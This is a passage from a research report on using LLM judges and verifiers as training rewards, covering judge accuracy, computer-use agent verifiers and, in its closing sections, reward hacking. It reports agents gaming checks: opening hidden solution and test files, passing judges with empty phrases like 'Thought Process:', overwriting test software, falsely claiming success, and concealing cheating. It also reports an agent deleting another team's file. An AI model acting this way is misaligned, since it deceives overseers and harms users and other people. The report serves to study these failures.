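| 32B judge, prompted only | 41.9% | 16.5% |
| 32B judge, trained on the policy's answers | 43.4% | 18.8% |

When both had reference answers, the trained judge led the rule-based checker Math-Verify by 7.6 points on difficult-to-check problems (43.2% to 35.7%), but by only 1.2 points on problems with simple answers. A judge is much slower than a rule, so it is probably worth using mainly where rules fail.

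Training the judge helped only under certain conditions. When the 1.7-billion-parameter judge trained on its own answers, the policy's accuracy fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.8%. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that the judge has to be considerably more capable than the policy. This is consistent with results from code training, where Gupta and Joshi report a best reward of 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one.

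The source of the judge's training answers also mattered. Judges trained on answers from Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-8B became better at judging those models, but the policies trained with these judges reached only 41.1% and 40.4%, no better than with the 32B judge without this training. As with step scorers, accuracy on a fixed collection of answers was a poor predictor of how well a judge worked as a reward.

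### A judge that can run code

A judge that only reads a solution may accept a calculation because it looks plausible. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lets the judge check a solution over several turns and run Python code as it does so. The judge examines each solution in two passes. The forward pass starts from the problem and checks whether each step follows. The backward pass starts from the final answer and checks whether it satisfies every condition in the problem, which can expose a plausible argument that ignored a condition. The judge's score is the probability it gives to the word "True" in its verdict, combined across the two passes.

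A single model, Qwen3-4B, learned both roles. It first learned to imitate 15,000 synthetic examples of checking, then trained on 50,000 more with a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. For each test problem, several judges each chose one solution from the same 128 candidates.

| Judge | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model, 70B | 55.4% | 91.5% | 40.0% |
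| Step scorer, 7B | 70.2% | 95.4% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted only | 72.4% | 92.2% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to check with tools | 79.0% | 93.3% | 53.3% |

*AgentV-RL* reports a 25.2-point improvement over an outcome reward model, but that model was one of the weaker judges on MATH-500. The gain over the same model without the new training was 6.6 points. A version without tools also beat the original model, so part of that gain came from the checking method rather than the code. On AIME 2024, the lead over the step scorer amounts to two of the 30 problems.

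The judge used an average of 8,349 tokens per solution and took 323 seconds, compared with 2,560 tokens and 119 seconds for the original model. At R1-Zero's 512 attempts per training step, it would generate about 4.3 million tokens per step. Zhang and colleagues used it to select and correct solutions but did not train a solver against it, so it is unknown whether its judgments would stay reliable if a solver learned its weaknesses.

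### A second grader for proofs

A judge may give a proof the right score despite misunderstanding it. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a training system designed to address this problem. Mathematicians first scored a sample of model-written proofs, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. A grader model then learned to list a proof's faults and predict the mathematicians' score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its prediction and their score.

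Under that reward, a grader that correctly scores a proof 0.5 gets full marks even if the fault it describes doesn't exist. The researchers therefore trained a second grader, the *meta-verifier*, on mathematicians' ratings of the first grader's reports, to check whether the listed faults exist and justify the score. The first grader's reward is now multiplied by the second grader's rating, so a correct score justified by a nonexistent fault can receive no reward. By the meta-verifier's own ratings, the average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same.

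The model that writes the proofs must also assess its own work. With the format correct, its reward is

0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its self-score) × (quality of its self-assessment)

If the proof has a fatal flaw, a model that reports the flaw and explains it correctly earns 0.24, while one that claims the proof is complete earns 0. If the proof has a minor gap, an accurate self-assessment brings the reward to 0.62, compared with at most 0.50 for claiming the proof is perfect. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1, so the model earns more by finding and fixing a flaw than by only reporting it.

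As the writer improves, its mistakes become harder to find, and the grader needs new labelled examples to learn from. To produce them, the grader writes several independent reports on each new proof. If enough of the reports with the lowest score pass the second grader's check, the proof gets that score. If no report finds a genuine fault, the proof gets a score of 1. Unclear cases are either sent to mathematicians or discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely.

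Human experts graded the contest solutions. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest where the best human score was 90. It also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems, but its own grader scored the answers. The contest results relied on a very large search, which started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 reports on each proof. The contest results show that the whole system works, but not how much the second grader contributed.

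### Judges that approve empty answers

In the most extreme failures, a judge accepts a response that contains no work. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered this problem when a training run went wrong, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B judging each response against a reference answer. The responses suddenly shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 other questions, 94.26% of the trained model's outputs consisted only of the phrase "Thought Process:", and the judge marked about 90% of all its outputs correct.

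Zhao and colleagues then gave ten empty responses, such as a colon or "Solution", to a range of judges on five sets of questions. For most of the judges, they also measured how well the judge agreed with people about 500 ordinary responses.

| Judge | Agreement with people (kappa) | Empty responses accepted, average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
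| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| General-Verifier | 0.70 | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

How well a judge agreed with people on ordinary responses did not predict how well it rejected empty ones. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, but accepted more than four times as many empty responses. The usual agreement tests contain genuine attempts, so they are little help in predicting how a judge will handle empty responses, which appear only once a policy has started to exploit the judge.

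In one experiment, Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on problems whose answers were equations and matrices, using General-Verifier, a small model built to compare answers, as the judge. General-Verifier's judgments had matched people's on 82.7% of 168 difficult comparisons, but average accuracy fell from 13.3% to 9.5% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge instead, accuracy rose to 31.8%. Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that even a slightly imperfect verifier can spoil training. However, random errors at a rate of 17.3% should only have slowed learning, so the policy may well have learned to produce answers that the verifier wrongly accepts. The same verifier worked well on competition problems with simpler answers.

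Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which five of ten runs collapsed on MATH, mostly into empty outputs within about 170 steps. In one of these runs, according to *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), the policy wrote coherent solutions until step 149 and almost nothing by step 170. The reward alone would not have revealed the collapse.

### How well the defences worked

Asking the judge to reason first does not reliably reduce these errors. Zhao and colleagues combined written reasoning with a majority vote over five verdicts. Qwen2.5-72B then accepted 50.9% of empty responses, down from 66.8%, but Qwen2.5-7B accepted 40.4%, up from 12.6%.

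Hiding the question from the judge worked much better in mathematics than on a set of general reasoning questions. With the question hidden, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 2.8% of empty responses on MATH, down from 78.7%, and none on GSM8K. On the general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges sometimes solve the problem themselves and compare their own answer, not the policy's, with the reference. This defence requires a reference answer, so it can't protect a judge of open-ended reports.

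The third approach is to train the judge on bad examples. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the opening sentence of each, labelled these as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. They used the combined set to train Master-RM-7B, the last judge in the table. A similar judge trained without the extra examples accepted only 1.1% of empty responses on average, so most of the resistance came from the ordinary training. The extra examples mainly reduced the worst case, from 11.5% to 2.9%.

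Those tests used a fixed list of phrases, while a policy in training keeps trying new ones. *AdvJudge-Zero* ran a more demanding test by training policies against its hardened judges. The number of empty outputs accepted as correct fell from 11,594 to 74, out of 160,000 outputs in each condition.

The type of judge also matters. Gupta and Joshi report that simple patterns fooled generative judges in up to 77.9% of cases, while discriminative judges, which output a verdict without writing anything, resisted them. In RLLM, judges that wrote out their reasoning produced better policies than scalar models did. Both results can hold because RLLM's reflects how well the judges told good attempts from bad ones, which is a different skill from rejecting a response that contains no attempt.

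Even a judge that resists empty phrases can miss the mistakes of stronger models. In another study in the survey, a judge without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. A judge that is adequate at the start of training may therefore accept most of the policy's mistakes by the end. This is a good reason to keep retraining the judge, as DeepSeek did with its proof grader.

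### Length, style and missing criteria

Judges also respond to features that have little to do with quality. Gunjal and colleagues note that preference-trained reward models tend to pick up on length and formatting. In the chat experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues, when the judge scored attempts one at a time, the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval rose by 7.0 points, but by only 2.6 after adjusting for length. When the judge compared all pairs, the rise was 10.0 points before the adjustment and 6.4 after it. Longer replies thus seem to explain well over half of the first gain and about a third of the second.

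Style can also sway a comparison. Zhao and colleagues cite a study in which inserting a phrase such as "wait, let me think about it" between two responses made reasoning models favour the second one. Having the judge read each pair in both orders cancels a simple preference for first or second place, but not a preference for length or confident wording, because those features stay with the response in either order.

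Rubrics reduce these biases by directing the judge to specific content, but they can leave out what matters. In the bus example, the most heavily weighted criterion requires the report to give a lifetime cost but does not require the cost to be correct. A judge that applied the rubric perfectly would give a report with an invented figure the full five points. Comparing the judge's verdicts with an expert's on each criterion would not reveal the problem, because the expert would also mark the criterion as met. Someone has to compare the highest-scoring reports with what the city needed to know, and revise the rubric when the two differ.

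## Judging whole runs of agents that use computers

When an agent works in a browser, it leaves dozens of screenshots, a list of clicks and its own commentary. A judge has to work out what happened from these records, and the commentary may be wrong. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models do this. It covers 1,302 runs by four models on 351 web tasks, ranging from online shopping to IT management forms. Six researchers who work on web agents labelled every run for success, unwanted side effects and pointless repetition. A second person labelled one group of runs, and the two labellers agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

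### Judges that believe the agent

The most precise of the 12 judges in the study, GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8%, so about three in ten of the runs it accepted were failures. The scripted checks that came with the benchmarks had a precision of 83.8% but recognised only 55.9% of the successes, compared with 83.1% for GPT-4o. One script failed an agent for answering in a full sentence instead of just "Acadia National Park". The scripts also changed the ranking of the agents. On the WebArena tasks, they gave the Qwen2.5-VL agent a higher success rate than the GPT-4o agent (29.5% to 25.6%), while the human labels put GPT-4o ahead (42.3% to 33.3%).

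A judge with low precision may still work as a reward. People labelled about 27% of the runs as successes. At that success rate, the GPT-4o judge has a false positive rate of about 14% and a J of 0.70, while the scripts have a false positive rate of about 4% and a J of 0.52. If the errors were random, training would run at about 66% of full speed with the judge and about 60% with the scripts, according to the formula for learning speed.

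But the judge's errors followed a pattern. In one run, the user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened a product in the first row and wrote that it was the right one, and the judge agreed. In another, the agent tried several times to apply a search filter and failed, but reported success, and the judge repeated the claim. In a third, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put it in the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it.

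A test with the smaller GPT-4o mini suggests that such judges rely heavily on the agent's account. The judge's precision was 64.5% with the final screenshot and 60.7% when it saw only the agent's actions and reasoning, without the screenshot or the *accessibility tree* (a text outline of the elements on a page). A policy trained against such a judge could raise its reward by describing its work more confidently. When the judge reported a side effect, it was right only about 7% of the time.

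### Choosing what the judge sees

WebVoyager, a widely used benchmark of tasks on live websites, comes with a judge that reads the screenshots and the agent's final answer, but not the list of actions. On 300 of the benchmark's tasks, it agreed with people 85.3% of the time. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, tested the judge on newer agents, using GPT-4o as the underlying model, and found that it agreed with people only 73.9% of the time. The main cause of disagreement was final answers that claimed things the agent had not done. Long runs caused further errors because they contained too many screenshots for the model to handle well.

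Developers had reported success rates near 90% on WebVoyager. Xue and colleagues assembled 300 tasks, 75 of them new and the rest taken or adapted from earlier benchmarks. When people graded the runs, OpenAI's Operator succeeded on 61.3% of the tasks and four of the other five agents on about 30%. The change of judge explains only part of this difference, because WebVoyager's tasks were also easier, and a simple program that searched Google and opened one of the results could solve 51% of them.

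Xue and colleagues built a replacement called WebJudge. It first lists the key requirements of the task, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating. It then describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5 and keeps those above a threshold. Finally, it judges the run using the requirements, the selected screenshots and the list of actions. It ignores the agent's final answer, which removes one source of false claims, but it may not notice when an agent finds the right price and reports the wrong one.

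WebJudge agreed with people 85.7% of the time when it ran on o4-mini, a reasoning model. On the AgentRewardBench runs, its precision was 73.7% with GPT-4o and 82.0% with o4-mini. The new design added about four points over the earlier best judge, which also used GPT-4o, and switching to o4-mini added about eight more. The o4-mini version was also much stricter than people were, giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet a success rate of 33.3% on WebArena, compared with 55.1% from people.

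### How the Universal Verifier works

In April 2026, Microsoft published the Universal Verifier, the system behind the face-wash example at the start of this report. It judges only computer-use tasks. Rosset and colleagues designed it around a rubric that a model writes from the task description before seeing the run. In earlier versions, one model call both wrote the rubric and scored the run, and the model tended to choose criteria that the agent had already met.

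Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of the verifier's improvement during development to better rubrics. A common fault was including criteria the user never asked for. For a task about finding a concert and looking up songs by its performers, an early rubric also required ticket prices and web links. The run earned 5 of 9 points and failed, but without the extra criteria it earned 5 of 6, above the passing threshold of 0.8.

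Another fault was penalising one mistake several times. An agent had to find the longest surname among the members of two boy bands and report that member's net worth. It picked Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. The improved rubric deducts points for the wrong name, but not for then looking up Timberlake's net worth correctly.

Once the rubric is fixed, the verifier rates every screenshot against every criterion and keeps the most relevant few for each one, so a screenshot that matters only to the first criterion does not compete with fifty later screenshots. The verifier scores the run twice, first from the agent's text alone and then with the screenshots as well. When the text and screenshots conflict, the screenshots take precedence. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2%, but a screenshot of the paper's abstract showed 2.8%.

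A separate pass then searches for side effects that no rubric could have anticipated. For example, a user asked an agent to compare delivery times for a car part, and the agent also put the part in the shopping cart. The last steps decide the outcome and classify any failures. For a run with 47 screenshots and three criteria, the whole procedure took 65 model calls.

### Scoring a run that hits a login wall

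The process score is

(points earned on the criteria that apply) / (points available on the criteria that apply)

Some criteria are conditional and count only if their condition turns out to be true. Suppose a user asks an agent to add a shop's cheapest waterproof jacket to the cart in size medium, or to say so if that size is sold out. The size is in stock, but the shop requires a login to add anything to a cart, and the agent has no account. The table shows the scores for three possible runs.

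| Criterion | Points | A: reports the login wall | B: claims the jacket is in the cart | C: picks the wrong jacket, then reports the wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches the shop for size medium | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Picks the cheapest waterproof jacket | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Adds the chosen jacket to the cart | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Reports that the size is sold out, if it is | 2 | does not apply | does not apply | does not apply |
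| **Process score** | | 10/10 = 1.0 | 6/10 = 0.6 | 7/10 = 0.7 |
| **Outcome** | | failure | failure | failure |

Run A earns the four points for the cart although the cart is empty, because the agent did all it could and said clearly what had stopped it. Run B loses those points for its false claim. Run C loses points for its choice of jacket but not for the login wall. If the conditional criterion counted, run A would score only 10/12 because it did not report a shortage, even though there was none.

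The process score is higher for the agent that reported the obstacle accurately, which is useful behaviour to train. But the score depends on the verifier correctly judging that the agent could not have got past the obstacle.

### Agreement with people

Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on two sets of runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. In-house experts labelled 140 runs, and outside annotators managed by the company Browserbase labelled another 106. The two sets form a public benchmark called CUAVerifierBench. The table shows agreement with the outcome labels.

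| Verifier and model | In-house: kappa | False positives | False negatives | Outside: kappa | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
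| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

Giving the older judges the newer model reduced their false positives but usually made them reject many more successes. Kappa rose by 0.05 to 0.23 in three of the four comparisons and fell in the fourth. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its design. This is true of its overall agreement but less true of its very low false positive rate. The Universal Verifier accepted 36% of the failed in-house runs when it used GPT-4o, compared with 45% for WebVoyager's judge on the same model, and 15% when it used o4-mini, compared with 22% for WebJudge.

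The verifier also rejects about a third of the successful runs. If the rejected runs share a feature, such as an unusual route to the goal, training will discourage that feature.

The published rates imply that only about 17 of the 106 outside runs counted as successes. The verifier accepted about 12 of them, along with about 7 of the 89 failures, so more than a third of the runs it would have rewarded were failures. The 31% false negative rate is very uncertain because there were so few successes.

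The labels are biased in favour of the Universal Verifier. The in-house experts followed the same guidelines that shaped its design, and its designer used these 140 runs to measure successive versions. The outside annotators first judged each run without help, then saw the verifier's verdict and reasoning and could change their minds. The table uses their final labels. Against their initial labels, the verifier's kappa was only 0.39, and it rejected 62% of the runs they had labelled successes.

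The revised labels may well be more accurate. Of the 34 outcome judgments that changed, 31 went from success to failure, often because the verifier had pointed out a real problem. In one run, an agent had to find the cheapest used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set all the filters correctly but chose a car when a cheaper one was visible in the results. The annotator had trusted the careful procedure. Still, the annotators never saw the reasoning of WebJudge or WebVoyager's judge, so it could not persuade them as the verifier's reasoning could.

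The annotators' agreement with each other had a kappa of 0.57 at first and 0.53 after they saw the verifier's output. Rosset and colleagues say the verifier's 0.58 is about as high as human agreement. This is true only when the human labels already reflect the verifier's reasoning. Labels also depend on the guidelines annotators follow. An expert on the Microsoft team re-examined 30 AgentRewardBench runs that the original annotators had labelled successes and judged eight to be failures.

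### Verifiers that gather their own evidence

Screenshots may not show whether a document was saved, even if the verifier reads them perfectly. A script that checks the computer's state can, but someone has to write one for each task. Newer verifiers are agents that choose what to inspect after the run ends.

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier called VAGEN, which starts with the evidence that is easiest to gather: the last screenshot and a summary of the run. The summary keeps what the agent saw and did but leaves out its plans and analysis, which often contain errors. If this is not enough, VAGEN retrieves earlier screenshots. If it still needs more evidence, it operates the computer itself, by running commands or clicking through the interface. For example, it can open a shop's order page to check whether an agent bought a book.

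Cui and colleagues tested VAGEN on runs from the desktop benchmark OSWorld-Verified. Two reviewers first corrected the benchmark's labels. Among the runs of one agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, they found 34 successes that the benchmark's scripts had missed. VAGEN judged 92.9% of that agent's runs correctly, compared with 87.3% for ProRe, an earlier verifier that also probes the computer, and 73.8% for a judge that saw only the last screenshot. All three used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as their underlying model. VAGEN's precision and recall imply that it accepted about 11% of the failed runs.

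Access to earlier screenshots and tools for operating the computer both made VAGEN more accurate. Its accuracy against the uncorrected labels was 83.1% with both, 80.5% without the earlier screenshots, and 78.5% without the tools.

The approach assumes that checking whether a task was done is easier than doing it. Cui and colleagues support this by noting that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 55.9% of the tasks but judged 83.1% of the runs correctly. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because a verifier that accepted every run would also have been right 55.9% of the time.

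### Claims, observations and abstentions

VeriCUA, which a team from Google and the University of Hong Kong introduced in October 2026, has stricter rules about what counts as evidence. Sun and colleagues had it explore the computer to find which apps, folders and databases exist, and then write a rubric. Writing the rubric after the run risks the bias that Rosset and colleagues found when one call both wrote and scored the rubric. VeriCUA's instructions therefore allow a mandatory requirement only if the user's request implies it. VeriCUA may look for evidence in a folder it found while exploring, but may not make that folder another condition for success.

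VeriCUA labels each piece of evidence as *asserted* or *attested*. The agent's completion message is asserted, as is a screenshot taken before the action it is supposed to confirm. A file, a database record or a screenshot taken after the action is attested. Asserted evidence can suggest where to look but cannot satisfy a requirement. When VeriCUA has access to the computer, a requirement counts as met after one attested observation of something stored, such as a saved file. It counts as unmet only after two separate checks contradict it. VeriCUA judges the run a success if all mandatory requirements are met and a failure if any is unmet, and otherwise it *abstains*.

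In one test, the user asked for one video and the agent recorded three clips, then reported that it was done. The phone's media store showed three new files, so VeriCUA rejected the run. Both a judge that looked at the final screenshot and a checking script written by a model had accepted it.

Access to stored data mainly reduced how often VeriCUA abstained. On Android phone tasks, it decided 45% of the runs when it could only inspect the screen, and 82% when it could also read files and databases. It wrongly accepted 3 of the 41 failures in both cases.

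On 361 OSWorld runs, the screenshot judge had a false positive rate of 27.9%, compared with 13.9% for VeriCUA, which decided 78% of the runs. The screenshot judge is a weak comparison because it was given only the instruction and the last screen. The 13.9% probably overstates VeriCUA's errors, since Sun and colleagues estimate that about 18 of its 28 false positives were real successes that OSWorld's own checker had marked as failures. They give no such estimate for the screenshot judge, so the true size of the improvement is unclear.

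The advantage is smaller when only a recording is available. On OSReward, a set of 1,019 recorded runs with human labels, VeriCUA judged 87.2% correctly using the small model Gemini 3 Flash, while Claude Opus 4.8 judged 89.7% correctly in a single call. VeriCUA was slightly ahead on the hardest 284 runs, by 70.4% to 69.7%. But it used at least 345,000 tokens per recording, so a stronger model may be simpler when there is no live computer to inspect.

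### What abstention costs

The OSWorld rates imply roughly the following verdicts, taking the benchmark's own labels as correct.

| Label | Accepted | Rejected | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 successes | 114 | 4 | 42 |
| 201 failures | 28 | 136 | 37 |

VeriCUA rejected under 3% of successful runs, but it abstained on another 42, which made up more than half of its abstentions. Sun and colleagues count every abstention as a failure, so 29% of successful runs go unrewarded.

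The effect of an abstention depends on how developers use the verdicts. If they only want good runs for a model to imitate, they may lose a usable example. In GRPO, counting an abstention as a failure pushes the policy away from what the agent did. For example, if VeriCUA accepts two of eight attempts, rejects four and abstains on two, counting the abstentions as failures gives each accepted attempt an advantage of +1.73 and each of the other six −0.58. If the two undecided attempts were successes, the update makes the policy less likely to repeat correct work.

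Developers could instead leave undecided attempts out of the group. Accepted attempts then have an advantage of +1.41 and rejected ones −0.71, while undecided ones have no effect. Among the OSWorld runs that VeriCUA decided, J is about 0.80, compared with 0.57 when abstentions count as failures. But developers then discard 22% of the runs they generated, and the policy learns little about kinds of task that VeriCUA can rarely decide. The policy also has an incentive to leave too little evidence for a verdict when it fails, because it then avoids the penalty.

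A third possibility is to judge each run more than once. In a set of difficult Android runs, single passes reached a verdict on 67% to 77%. Combining several passes, including one that could inspect images, raised this to 87%, and 96% of those verdicts were correct. Each of these passes used more than 40,000 tokens.

### Deciding before the run is over

All the verifiers above judge a run only after the agent has stopped, even if it went wrong at the third step of fifty. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical method for stopping failing runs early. The method uses the scores that any verifier gives after each step to decide whether to continue, and it limits how often it stops runs that would have succeeded.

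After step t, it computes how much more typical the scores so far are of failed runs than of successful ones:

Mₜ = (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π)

Here g is the estimated chance of success given the scores so far, and π is the share of all runs that succeed. A simple statistical model learns g from a few hundred earlier runs whose outcomes are known. If half of all runs succeed and g has fallen to 0.2, Mₜ is 0.8/0.2 × 1 = 4. If only a quarter succeed, the same g gives an Mₜ of 4 × 0.25/0.75, or about 1.33, because a low estimate is less unusual when most runs fail.

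The method stops a run as soon as Mₜ exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, Sadhuka and colleagues take successful runs that they did not use to learn g and record the highest value Mₜ reached in each. They then choose a threshold that only a small share of such runs would cross. Using the highest value matters because a run that is checked after every step has many chances to cross the threshold. With their settings, the method needs at least 49 successful runs to keep the error below 10%. With fewer, it sets the threshold at infinity and never stops a run.

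The limit applies to what this report calls false negatives. On the question-answering set HotpotQA, with the limit at 40%, E-valuator stopped 78% of the failing runs and 31% of the successful ones. Stopping a run whenever the verifier's raw score fell below 0.4 stopped 84% of the failing runs and 60% of the successful ones. On competition mathematics, E-valuator cut token use by 16%, and accuracy dropped from 57% to 49%. Sadhuka and colleagues did not test it on computer use.

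Swapping the two kinds of run in the calculation lets the same method limit false positives instead. That guarantee would be more useful for a training reward, but it holds only for runs like those used to set the threshold, and each training update changes the policy's runs. Developers would have to keep labelling new runs and resetting the threshold.

### Use as a training reward

Cui and colleagues used VAGEN as the reward to train UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small computer-use agent. They trained it with GRPO on 6,000 synthetic desktop tasks, with 16 attempts at each. Its success rate on OSWorld-Verified rose from 22.4% to 34.3%, compared with 30.5% when ProRe was the reward. All the simpler judges in the comparison also improved the agent, including one that used only the last screenshot.

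The final test measured success on the benchmark, so the gain cannot come only from the policy learning to fool VAGEN. The 3.8-point lead over ProRe is less certain because it amounts to about 14 of 361 tasks. Cui and colleagues did not report whether VAGEN accepted more failed runs as training went on, which would show whether the policy had begun to exploit it.

The papers that introduced the other verifiers report no comparable result. Rosset and colleagues evaluated the Universal Verifier by its agreement with people and with other verifiers. Sun and colleagues proposed VeriCUA for reinforcement learning but reported no training run, and Xue and colleagues left WebJudge's use as a reward to future work.

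The amount of computation may be one obstacle. The VAGEN experiment required verdicts on 96,000 runs. VAGEN took about 15 steps to judge each of this agent's runs in the earlier accuracy test, so judging 96,000 at that rate would take more than 1.4 million steps. A verifier that operates the computer must also keep it exactly as the agent left it. VAGEN relies mainly on instructions and a second model to prevent changes when it checks the same run repeatedly, while VeriCUA can use only a fixed list of read-only commands.

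## When agents satisfy the check and not the task

Every verifier described so far accepts some failed attempts and rewards the policy for them. Small experiments with planted errors and training runs with judges that approved empty phrases have shown that policies can learn to exploit such mistakes. Commercial agents have had far more reinforcement learning, on tasks with more ways to pass the check without doing the work.

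Reward hacking is a behaviour, whatever leads the agent to it. *Reward-seeking* is a way of choosing actions, in which an agent works out what its grader will reward and acts on that belief. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that neither implies the other. Meinke (2026), who worked on the same project, describes all four combinations of having or lacking each in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*.

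| | Reasons about what will score well | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheats** | Games the unit tests because it expects a higher score | Repeats a trick that happened to earn reward |
| **Does not cheat** | Leaves the tests alone because it expects a grader to catch it | Solves the task as asked |

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case of an agent satisfying the check and not the task. A boat-racing agent circled a lagoon, hitting the same three targets over and over, and outscored human players by 20% without finishing the race.

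A model that avoids cheating because it expects to be caught looks the same as an honest one while its work is being monitored. Counting how often a model cheats therefore measures reward hacking but can miss reward-seeking.

### How often current agents cheat

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) counts cheating without relying on a judge. It adds a shortcut to all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, the repaired version of the command-line benchmark. The shortcut is a folder containing the reference solution and the held-out tests, placed where the agent can find it, and software records any access to those files. Five agents tried each task once under each of five instructions. The table shows how often they opened the files.

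| Added instruction | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 34.5% | 22.7% | 44.9% | 47.7% |
| Avoid unintended solutions | 17.4% | 15.9% | 11.8% | 25.0% | 59.8% |
| Do not exploit a possible information leak | 2.3% | 5.7% | 2.3% | 5.7% | 52.3% |
| Do not open solution or test files | 1.1% | 0% | 0% | 3.4% | 7.0% |
| Do not read this folder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.5% | 16.3% |

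Roth and colleagues consider the general warning in the second row the most realistic condition, because developers rarely know which weaknesses their tasks have. The warning reduced the rate by 43% to 54% for four of the agents. Gemini's rate rose by 12 points, but with one attempt per task, that difference could be due to chance.

The first row is harder to interpret. Roth and colleagues say a note in the folder indicated that agents should not explore it, but the note they published only describes the folder's contents. An agent with no other instruction could reasonably have thought it was allowed to look. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them. Roth and colleagues call their rates a lower bound because the software cannot detect other kinds of cheating. This is true for cheating in general, but the first row may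 still overstate how often agents knowingly broke a rule.

Cheating rates vary widely between benchmarks. Roth and colleagues also ran four of the models, all but Gemini, on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions and an agent can pass only by cheating. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of those tasks, but on at most 2% of the tasks in a third benchmark, EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 cheated most often of the four on Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench and least often on ImpossibleBench.

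In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that covers a wider range of work. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. The scenarios span 11 environments (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest, 62.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs and Grok 4.7 in 50.9% (InternetUA, 2026, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*). OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates, but rates can differ widely between models from the same developer. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

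Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes damage to other people's work. In an example from Faisal, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and filed no report. A checker that measured only free space would have accepted the run.

Agents may also conceal what they did. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). AISI's use of "cheating" does not necessarily imply an intent to deceive. AISI warns that cheating can make a model look more capable than it is and mislead users when success is hard to verify.

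NIST (2025), the US standards agency, adds that loopholes bias comparisons against models that follow the intent of the instructions. The same bias affects training because GRPO reinforces a cheat that passes the check and discourages failed honest attempts in the same group.

### When the policy can alter its own checker

An agent with broad access to a computer may be able to change the program that scores it. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reports that agents manipulated the evaluator in about half of the episodes in a benchmark by Atinafu and Cohen.

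Gupta and Joshi describe two studies of what happens when training rewards agents for satisfying the check and not the task. In Khalifa's study, the policy could overwrite the software that ran the tests. In two of eight cases trained with reinforcement learning alone, the policy learned to do so, and its true performance stalled while its reward kept rising. When supervised fine-tuning had prepared the model for hacking, it learned to do so in two of six cases, and performance collapsed. At its peak, hacking appeared in 80% to 90% of attempts.

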